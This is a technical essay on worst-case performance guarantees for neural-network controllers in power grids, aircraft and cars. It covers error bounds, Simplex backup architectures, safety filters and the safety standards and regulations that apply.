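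A more informative approach is to calculate how large the error could be at each distance from the training data. Suppose that the correct response changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the network's output by at most $L'$. At a distance $D$ from the nearest training example, the network's error is then at most

$$\text{error at that example}+(L+L')\,D$$

If the correct battery output rises by 1 MW per megawatt of demand, and the network was exactly right at a demand of 125 MW, the bound on its error at 135 MW is 20 MW. The actual error is 5 MW, because the network supplies 35 MW where 40 MW would have kept the usual margin. The bound is correct but very loose, at four times the actual error.

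Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, develop a tighter version for a special type of network. The bound from their earlier method was too low in up to 8.2 percent of cases, and the new one removed these violations. In a simulated task where several vehicles had to avoid one another, the average collision rate fell from 1.8 to 1.1 percent, which is a useful improvement but still far from a guarantee. The bound also requires a known $L$, which a grid may not have, because when protection disconnects a power station at a certain voltage, a tiny change in conditions has a very large effect.

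### Why one storm can defeat many controllers

The failure rate of one controller is a poor guide to how often many will fail at once. Suppose that 100 towns each use the battery network, and each network overloads its line in 1 of every 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, three or more towns would have an overload in the same hour about once in 700,000 years. If the towns all have the same demand in the same cold spell, all 100 lines overload together for about one hour in 11 years. The average number of overloads is the same in both cases, but the second is worse because neighbouring areas that could help one town could not help 100 at once.

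Engineers call this common-cause failure. Even if only 1 percent of each network's failures came from a cause that affected all of them, the chance of three or more overloads at once would be about 600 times higher than if all failures were independent.

Learned controllers are particularly exposed to failure of the whole fleet because a supplier can install the same network everywhere, and networks trained separately on similar data may have similar gaps. Lohn notes that differences between human operators give some protection against such a failure but also make it impractical to test every operator in depth. A single network is easier to test thoroughly, but any fault the tests miss is present at every site.

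The Iberian blackout shows how this works with conventional equipment. Many plants had similar control settings, and the same rise in voltage affected them within seconds of one another. As they disconnected, they raised the voltage for the rest. A study of a single plant at a fixed grid voltage would not have revealed this danger, because it came from the other plants' behavior.

### Can anyone limit the size of a future shift?

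An operator can use data to measure how much conditions have changed so far, but only slowly. To establish with 95 percent confidence that new conditions take up less than 1 in 100,000 hours, the operator would have to watch the grid for 34 years without encountering any. Testing the controller directly would take exactly as long.

Past conditions also may not predict future ones when the climate is changing. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite evidence that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, and projections that they will be broken by larger margins. An engineer who assumes that no condition will become more than five times as likely is therefore making a prediction that could be wrong.

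One option is to make the assumption part of the guarantee and withdraw the guarantee if the assumption fails. This is honest but works badly for rare events. Suppose the operator has assumed an average of at most five peaks per decade. With an average of five, chance alone would produce nine or more peaks in about 7 percent of decades. The operator would therefore have to see ten in a decade before rejecting the assumption at 95 percent confidence, and the line might have overloaded during all ten.

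Physical limits can give part of a guarantee a firmer basis. If protection at the town's substation cuts the supply when demand exceeds 160 MW, the line will never have to serve a higher demand, however the weather or the town's economy changes. Engineers can then prove a floor for all demand up to 160 MW. The floor is −20 MW with a charged battery and −60 MW with an empty one. The operator can use these figures to plan how much load to be ready to disconnect, without forecasting demand. The figures still depend on the line being able to carry 100 MW and on the protection working, and an ice storm could affect both.

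## Can a simpler backup controller supply the guarantee?

Engineers who cannot prove a performance floor for a learned controller can try to prove one for a simpler backup controller that takes over when necessary. In the usual arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, the learned controller normally runs the plant. The backup is simple enough to analyse and can keep the plant safe, but it may do so inefficiently. A runtime monitor watches the plant, and a switching rule determines which controller is in charge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

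The guarantee comes from the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, so it no longer depends on the size of the neural network. Retraining also matters much less. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller, whereas, strictly speaking, each update resets a testing record to zero. They also warn that a backup does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

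### Switching while recovery is still possible

A monitor that waits until the plant breaks a limit will usually switch too late. Consider a car heading for a wall at speed $v$, with brakes that can slow it by at most $b$. It can stop in time only if its distance from the wall, $D$, satisfies

$$D\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second. Once it is 35 metres from an obstacle, it will hit it whichever controller is in charge. If the monitor and brakes together take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow, so the switch to the backup controller has to be triggered at least 50 metres from the obstacle.

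The battery has a similar limit. If demand may stay at 140 MW for another $r$ hours, the battery must be able to supply 40 MW throughout to keep the line within its limit, so the stored energy $s$ must be at least $40\,r$ MWh. With an hour and a half to go and 50 MWh left, the line may still be within its limit, but no controller can guarantee that it will stay there, because that could take 60 MWh.

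Control engineers call the largest set of recoverable states the viability kernel. They can compute it in advance by starting with the states that break a limit and repeatedly adding every state from which no permitted action avoids the states already in the set. The remaining states are recoverable. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a standard version that does this on a grid of states, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

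The alternative is to check states one at a time while the plant is running. The monitor calculates the state $x'$ that the learned controller's proposed action would lead to, and simulates the backup from there. It accepts the action only if

$$\phi_t(x')\in C\ \text{ for all } t\le T,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_T(x')\in C_b$$

Here $\phi_t(x')$ is the state that the backup would reach after time $t$, and $C$ is the set of states within the limits. $C_b$ is a smaller set in which the backup can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For a car, $C_b$ can be standing still in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its designers use flying in safe circles instead.

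If the check fails, the backup takes over. The previous check showed that the backup can recover from the present state, so if the backup can recover the plant from its starting state, it can always do so later, as long as the simulation is accurate. Hobbs and colleagues note that the prediction may become more sensitive to errors as the simulated recovery gets longer.

This check can replace a proof about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows the backup to be a neural network. If the backup fails to find a new recovery that passes the check, the plant follows the last recovery that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, this provably prevented collisions, although the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

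### Changing an action as little as possible

Switching is abrupt. A safety filter instead looks for the safe action closest to the one that the learned controller proposed. For a plant described by $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, it solves this problem at every step:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ |u-u_{\text{des}}|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\ge0$$

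Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed action and $U$ is the set of possible actions. The function $h$ is zero or positive on the recoverable set, much like a barrier certificate with its sign reversed, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The constraint lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large but prevents it from falling once it reaches zero.

For the car, $h=D-v^2/(2b)$. With $\alpha(h)=kh$, the constraint limits the acceleration to

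$$a\ \le\ b\left(\frac{kh}{v}-1\right)$$

If $k$ is 1 per second and the car is doing 20 metres per second, the filter prevents acceleration at 60 metres from the wall, and requires half braking at 50 metres and full braking at 40. A switch would do nothing until 40 metres and then brake as hard as possible.

On the power line, the filter only has to ensure that the battery supplies at least $d-100$ MW. At a demand of 138 MW, the network outputs 36.5 MW, and the filter raises this to 38 MW.

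A filter guarantees safety only if every recoverable state has at least one action that satisfies the constraint. At a demand of 145 MW, the battery would have to supply 45 MW, which is more than it can, so the filter's calculation has no solution. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that unmodelled behaviour or sensor noise often causes the same problem in practice. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism that relaxes the limits so that the calculation always has a solution. For the battery at 145 MW, the sensible solution is full output.

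### A backup rule for the battery

A backup for the battery network can be a single line of arithmetic. For demand above 95 MW,

$$u=\min(40,\ d-95)$$

The margin is then 5 MW up to a demand of 135 MW and falls linearly to zero at 140 MW, so the rule guarantees a margin of at least zero over the whole peak range as long as the battery is charged. The rule gives the same output as the network below 125 MW and does better above that, so the network has no advantage here. To be worth using, a real learned controller would need some other advantage, such as charging the battery when electricity is cheap.

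Suppose the network would break the floor with probability $p$. The monitor misses a share $m$ of those dangerous hours, and the backup fails in a share $b$ of the ones it is called on to rescue. If false alarms do no harm,

$$\Pr(\text{fail})=p\,\big(m+(1-m)\,b\big)$$

When the battery is charged, the network overloads the line in 1 of every 100,000 hours. If the monitor misses 5 percent of these overloads, independently of their cause, and the backup always works, the failure probability falls to 1 in 2 million. The other rows of the table cover cases where the overloads and the monitor's misses have connected causes.

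| Situation | Dangerous hours not rescued | Failure probability per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Monitor misses 5% independently | 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| Same, but the battery is too empty in a fifth of the dangerous hours | 24% | 1 in 420,000 |
| 5% misses, but half of the dangerous hours come in ice storms that also disable the sensor | 52.5% | 1 in 190,000 |

In the last row, the improvement falls from twentyfold to less than twofold. As with detectors of unfamiliar conditions, the 5 percent has to be the miss rate during dangerous hours, not ordinary ones.

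The backup's protection depends on how the sensor fails. If the sensor stops reporting, the monitor can treat the missing reading as an alarm. The backup rule also uses the demand reading, but without one it can discharge the battery at its full 40 MW, which protects the line for two hours at demand up to 140 MW. A meter that freezes at 118 MW is worse, because the reading looks normal. A backup that relied on the same laser scanner as the learned controller would also have been misled in the shiny hallway where Ivanov and colleagues tested their cars. *Physical AI* (2026) lists up-to-date estimates of the plant's state, with justified error bounds, among a safety filter's requirements.

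The rule is also limited by the size of the battery. On the climbing three-and-a-half-hour peak, it would empty a full battery after about two and a half hours, when demand is only 134 MW. Under the network, the battery would last about six minutes longer. The improvement in the second row therefore applies to shorter peaks or a larger battery.

### Backups in service

The best-documented backup of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from human pilots and has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014. The U.S. Air Force photo report *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (March 2026) shows technicians maintaining it. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre. When that path, with a safety buffer, would meet the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls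 up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying into the ground, which make up three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The saves show that the system works in real emergencies, but they are too few to confirm the 98 percent figure. Even if the system had never missed, 12 saves would show only that its miss rate is below 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

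Even a 98 percent rescue rate reduces failures only by a factor of 50. To bring the battery network from one failure in 100,000 hours to the National Academies' baseline of one in a billion, the monitor and backup could fail in no more than 1 of every 10,000 dangerous hours. Confirming that rate by direct testing would take about 30,000 such hours without a failure.

An early system with a learned main controller managed cooling in Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it read thousands of sensors every five minutes, used neural networks to predict energy use, and chose the cooling settings. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The rest had to pass one set of limits in the cloud and another at the data centre, and if the AI still broke a constraint, the system switched automatically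 to a neutral state. Conventional rules or the operators could take over at any time.

Energy efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later, even though the engineers had confined the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. These figures measure average savings. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the backup took over or how warm the servers became when it did, so the results are weak evidence for a performance floor. Cooling is also a favourable case because well-tried rules for it already existed.

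*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested a neural controller with a backup on a detailed model of a microgrid, a small local grid with several energy sources. The system maintained the specified safety properties even when an attacker tampered with the neural controller's inputs. A microgrid is closer to the battery example than an aircraft is, but this result comes from a model, not a grid in service.

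### The ASTM standard for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the Simplex idea into engineering requirements. ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. The "complex function" it bounds may be a neural network, a purchased component without the usual documentation, or a person.

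Its central idea is coverage. Designers work out the set of conditions $D_{R,i}$ in which each recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and the set $D_{M,j}$ in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour. The arrangement covers only the conditions in both:

$$D=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{R,i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{M,j}\Big)$$

Designers must ensure that the aircraft relies on the arrangement only inside $D$. In the battery example, recovery coverage ends at 140 MW, or at a lower level if the stored energy runs short. Monitor coverage ends when the ice storm disables the sensor, and even an excellent backup cannot make up for that loss.

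ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A separate component must check incoming data for impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and for consistency with known behaviour. The consistency check could catch a frozen demand meter. The recovery function may use only data that has passed these checks.

F3269 does not set a failure probability. A separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Under the standard, the arrangement counts as having failed if the recovery function cannot keep the aircraft within its limits.

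### When no backup is good enough

An adequate backup controller is least likely to exist in extreme conditions, which is when engineers most want one. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a power grid has no similar fallback that keeps the power on for everyone.

The usual reply is that the backup need not do as much as the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. On the power line, the backup could disconnect some customers. The battery holds 25 MWh too little for the climbing peak, so the town has to go without that much energy. If the backup knows how long the peak will last and acts at the start, it can disconnect about 7 MW throughout. If it supplies only what the line needs and disconnects no one until the battery is empty, it has to disconnect 36 to 40 MW for the last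 39 minutes.

This reply works for protecting the line, but it changes the guarantee. The operator can promise that the line will stay within its limit but can no longer promise that the whole town will have power. To promise both, the operator would need a larger battery or a stronger line.

A backup can also rely on a wrong model of the plant. If the parallel line fails, the backup rule overloads the remaining line just as the network does, because it too responds only to demand. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* adds a second monitor that compares each observed change in the plant with the change that the verified model allows. While the two match, the learned controller may choose only among actions proved safe. When they don't, the proof no longer applies, and the program tries to learn how to return to conditions that the model describes. That may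 well be better than continuing to follow a wrong model, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance.

### When the backup takes over too often

A very cautious monitor would leave the plant running on its backup most of the time, which defeats the purpose of the learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional form of Simplex, the backup stays in control forever after a single alarm. A learned cooling controller that saves 30 percent would therefore save nothing after its first alarm.

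Phan and colleagues return control to the network once it is safe, and retrain the network when it has proposed an unsafe action. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes building the monitor's limits into the training reward so that the network learns to stay within them. The monitor can also switch to the backup controller later. In the microgrid simulations, it switched only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

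The objection is weak for rare conditions, because a monitor that always switched the battery to the backup controller above 125 MW would use the backup for about two hours and forty minutes per decade.

Switching late leaves less room for delays and measurement errors. To decide how late Auto GCAS should act, its designers had pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They chose to have the system act within the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and the requirements put "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. A grid operator might likewise turn off a monitor that raised too many false alarms, which would remove the guarantee.

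### When switching itself causes trouble

Two controllers that are each stable can be unstable when the system alternates between them. Suppose a plant has two deviations, $x$ and $y$. Under one controller, each step changes $(x,y)$ to $(2y,0)$, and under the other, to $(0,2x)$. Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, starting from $(1,0)$ with the second controller, the state goes to $(0,2)$, then $(4,0)$, then $(0,8)$, and keeps growing.

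A badly designed monitor could cause rapid switching on the power line. At a demand of 138 MW, the line carries 101.5 MW under the network's control and 98 MW under the backup rule. A monitor that checks only the present load on the line would switch to the backup during an overload, then return control to the network as soon as the load was within the limit. The overload would then recur and the cycle would repeat, leaving the line overloaded half the time.

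The remedy in both cases is to keep a controller in charge for longer after a switch. In the first example, the deviation disappears if either controller stays in charge for two steps. On the power line, the monitor could keep the backup in control until demand falls below 120 MW, or it could check the network's proposed action instead of the present load. Hobbs and colleagues call keeping the backup in control "latching". Auto GCAS latches temporarily, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a safe course. ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching and requires them to prevent harmful jumps when control passes from one controller to another.

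Filters avoid most sudden jumps but can create other problems. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites research on filters that cause a plant to settle in an unwanted state, cycle endlessly or drift without limit. In the first case, for example, a car might stop safely in front of an obstacle and never find a way around it. The filter has kept the car safe, but a performance floor that includes reaching the destination needs a further proof.

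Another risk is that many sites will switch at once, much as the plants in Spain disconnected together. If 100 towns all switch at a demand of 135 MW, each battery's output jumps from 35 to 40 MW, and the grid has to absorb a sudden change of 500 MW. Switching at 125 MW avoids the jump because the network and the backup rule both supply 30 MW at that demand.

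## What do regulators and infrastructure operators require?

Several industries already have numerical limits on how often a safety function may fail. These limits were written mostly with hardware in mind, but they also apply to systems that include a learned controller.

### The numbers that already exist

The safety standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For a function needed more often or continuously, each level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

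| Level | Failures per demand (rarely needed functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The battery network runs continuously and overloads its line about once a decade, or $1.1\times10^{-5}$ times per hour, which is slightly too often for SIL 1. Its backup controller is needed only during the peak, so the per-demand scale applies. A backup that fails at one peak in 20 falls in the SIL 1 band, but one that fails at one peak in four meets no SIL.

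In aviation, a failure condition is catastrophic if it would cause several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. European and American rules for large aircraft require each such condition to have a probability of no more than about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one. To derive the $10^{-9}$ figure, regulators estimated that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gives $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately and covers all its possible causes.

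Electricity has two well-known criteria. Under the N-1 rule, operators run the grid so that it stays within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. This is a worst-case guarantee over a list of events and does not use probabilities. The battery example fails it, because without the battery the line would be up to 40 MW over its limit. The town would need a stronger line or a plan for disconnecting customers, because better software would not help.

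The other criterion is a planning target, common in North America, under which a region should have enough generation that it runs short on no more than one day in ten years on average. Planners count every day with a shortage equally, whether the shortage lasts ten minutes or ten hours and however large it is. If they counted line overloads the same way, the battery network's one bad peak per decade would exactly meet the target.

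Neither criterion gives a failure rate for a controller. The N-1 rule mainly covers equipment that stops working, but a faulty controller may keep running and give wrong instructions.

### Why software follows a process instead

Because hardware wears out, a manufacturer can run a thousand identical relays, count the failures and calculate a rate. Software instead fails because of programming faults, which are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. Its failure rate depends on how common those conditions are, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot demonstrate the lowest rates.

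Standards committees therefore chose to prescribe how engineers develop software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst consequence of its failure. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Meeting all the objectives doesn't establish a failure rate for the program. When safety engineers add up the probabilities for a catastrophic failure, they normally include only hardware and rely on the level's objectives to keep software faults acceptably rare.

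IEC 61508 works in much the same way, listing recommended techniques for each SIL. Its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

This process doesn't suit neural networks well. Nobody writes a requirement for each of a network's constants, so there is little to trace. Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise is also uninformative. In the battery example, tests at demands of 90 MW and 130 MW would together exercise both units on and off. The line would stay within its limit in both tests, so the engineers would have complete coverage without discovering the overload above 135 MW.

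*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between the repeated, data-driven cycles of machine learning and the fixed stages and documents that aviation standards prescribe. It cites a review that found no single method is enough at every level of criticality, because formal verification, runtime monitoring and design restrictions each meet only some certification objectives.

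### Aviation is writing a new process

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) states that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, so the existing targets for aircraft still apply. EASA asks for evidence that the learned component works safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, including robustness testing, monitoring in service, representative training data and a clear link to the safety assessment of the aircraft. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions.

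EASA's requirements set out a process. They call for an "appropriate level of performance" but set no figure for the network, so the applicant has to show how the network, its monitors and any backup together meet the target for the aircraft.

EASA wants the amount of evidence required to depend on how much people rely on the AI. An AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its results.

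The detailed rules are not final. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). EASA wrote the proposal in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

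EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels, from systems that only process information to Level 3, where the AI may act with little or no human intervention. The battery network would be at Level 3. EASA's earlier technical guidance covered Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, the agency released a draft that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and gave the industry ten weeks to comment.

Similarly, the UK Civil Aviation Authority judged in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* that the current specifications for small aircraft are inadequate for machine learning.

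A joint committee of two industry standards bodies, the European EUROCAE and the American SAE, has been writing the matching engineering standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the document as a draft due by 31 December 2026.

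*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that the standard divides development into two halves. Engineers first design the learned model and check that it does what they intended, then implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify it there. In the second half, they have to show that the program in use behaves the same way as the trained network despite rounding and other differences, which *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) calls semantics preservation.

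If regulators recognise the standard as expected, following it will be an accepted way to comply with the new rules. But *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* notes that the new processes leave room for interpretation and do not aim to prescribe particular tools or methods. An applicant might therefore satisfy the standard with either a mathematical proof or tests.

### Functional safety and nuclear power

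ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and no adequate methods are known for the third. The report also distinguishes AI components that perform a safety function from those that only run alongside one. The battery network might belong in the first or second class because it is small enough to analyse by hand, but a network with millions of constants would be much harder to classify.

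TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but does not require any numerical performance level or process. ISO and IEC have been developing a more formal specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

IEC 61226, a standard for instruments and controls in nuclear plants, is unusual in limiting the reliability that designers may claim. Its 2009 edition suggested that about one failure in 10,000 demands may be an appropriate limit for any single system containing software, even if its developers followed the strictest standards. A designer who needs a lower failure probability has to add a different kind of system rather than claim more for the first. This seems a sensible precaution for learned controllers too, because it prevents the safety argument from depending entirely on a very optimistic estimate for one component.

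In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators advise developers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed. The paper offers shared principles but does not set a failure rate for AI.

### The EU AI Act leaves the number to the provider

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic or of the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires such systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 9 also requires providers to test the system against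 metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance.

The Act therefore requires providers to choose numbers but doesn't set a minimum. A provider of the battery network could truthfully declare that the line stays within its limit 99.999 percent of the time. Article 13 partly corrects this by requiring the instructions to also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance. A provider who knew about the overload above 135 MW would have to disclose it, but one who had never tested or analysed the network at that demand would have nothing to disclose.

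It is also unclear which grid controllers the Act covers. Its introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The battery network seems to qualify because it protects the line. An AI system that schedules power stations to save money might not, even though a bad schedule could overload the same line.

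These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### A minimum performance for automated lane keeping

Road vehicles have the closest thing to a legal performance floor. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further driver input. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. The regulation applies whether or not the system contains a neural network.

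One rule concerns cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision satisfies

$$\text{TTC}\ >\ \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, and TTC is the distance between the vehicles divided by that speed, measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 cm over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other vehicle holds a steady speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

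Multiplying both sides by $v_{\text{rel}}$ turns the rule into a distance:

$$D\ >\ \frac{v_{\text{rel}}^2}{2\times6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}\times v_{\text{rel}}$$

The first term is the distance needed to remove the difference in speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared, as for the car heading for a wall. The second allows for the 0.35 seconds before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the automated car must avoid a collision in every cut-in that leaves more than 11.8 metres. At twice the closing speed, the distance rises to 40.3 metres.

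This is a worst-case guarantee of the kind defined at the start. The conditions in the rule define the set $X$, the performance measure is the distance between the vehicles, and the floor is zero. The regulation sets similar floors for other situations. For example, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too close. It must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, when the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. At higher speeds, the system only has to try to reduce the potential for a collision.

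Outside these conditions, the regulation allows that a collision may be unavoidable, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy.

### How the regulation models a careful driver

The regulation forbids an automated lane-keeping system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would avoid it. An annex offers two models of this driver as guidance.

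| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a reaction to a cut-in | The other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | A calculation from both vehicles' positions and speeds shows a risk of collision |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | None separately |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Type of braking | Full braking only | In proportion to the risk |
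| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s², or 8.3 m/s² once the other vehicle is fully in front | 6 m/s² |

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the first driver needs a gap of about 21 metres. The gap shrinks by 4 metres while the driver judges the risk, 7.5 metres during the delay, and roughly 9.5 metres while the brakes build up to 7.6 m/s² and slow the car. The second driver needs about 18 metres once full braking is necessary, but can anticipate a collision and may already be braking gently, at up to 4 m/s². The same cut-in can therefore count as preventable under one model but not the other.

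The benchmark is also lower than the best achievable performance. The regulation expects that automated systems will be able to prevent some collisions that it classes as unpreventable for a human. A manufacturer can therefore meet the careful-driver standard with a controller that has large regret.

Both models assume a dry road with good grip, though the annex allows engineers to add road friction and weather to the scenarios. If the tyres could slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, the distance in the example above would rise from 11.8 to 28.5 metres. The regulation has no separate formula for slippery roads. It requires the system to adapt its speed to the conditions, and in extreme conditions it relies on backups. Bad weather is one of the events in which the system may have to ask the driver, who may have been doing something else, to take over. If the driver doesn't respond,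 the car performs a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, which can end with it stopping.

Besides setting a numerical requirement, the regulation requires manufacturers to document the system's design, operating domain and safety concept. The approval authority checks this with an audit, track tests and spot checks, which provide much weaker evidence than a proof over every permitted cut-in. The whole system must also be free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, without giving a rate.

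### The next driving rule has no single formula

A broader regulation for automated driving, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. Its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries that work under a different UN agreement. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the new framework on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. In Canada, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the framework will be enforceable only once the government has written it into domestic regulation.

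Automated driving will still have to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), but the way manufacturers show this is changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the global rule does not prescribe a single performance measure.

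Manufacturers may have considerable freedom in applying the benchmark. A British proposal of May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026) would have each manufacturer explain how it determines the careful-driver level. The manufacturer could compare its system with a simulated reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or judge the system's behaviour another way. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with different minimum levels of performance.

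The move away from a formula is understandable, because the new rule has to cover city streets as well as motorways, and no short list of situations could describe them all. But drivers and regulators can use Regulation 157 to calculate how close a cut-in an approved car must be able to handle. Under the new rule, they may have to look for the answer in the manufacturer's safety case.

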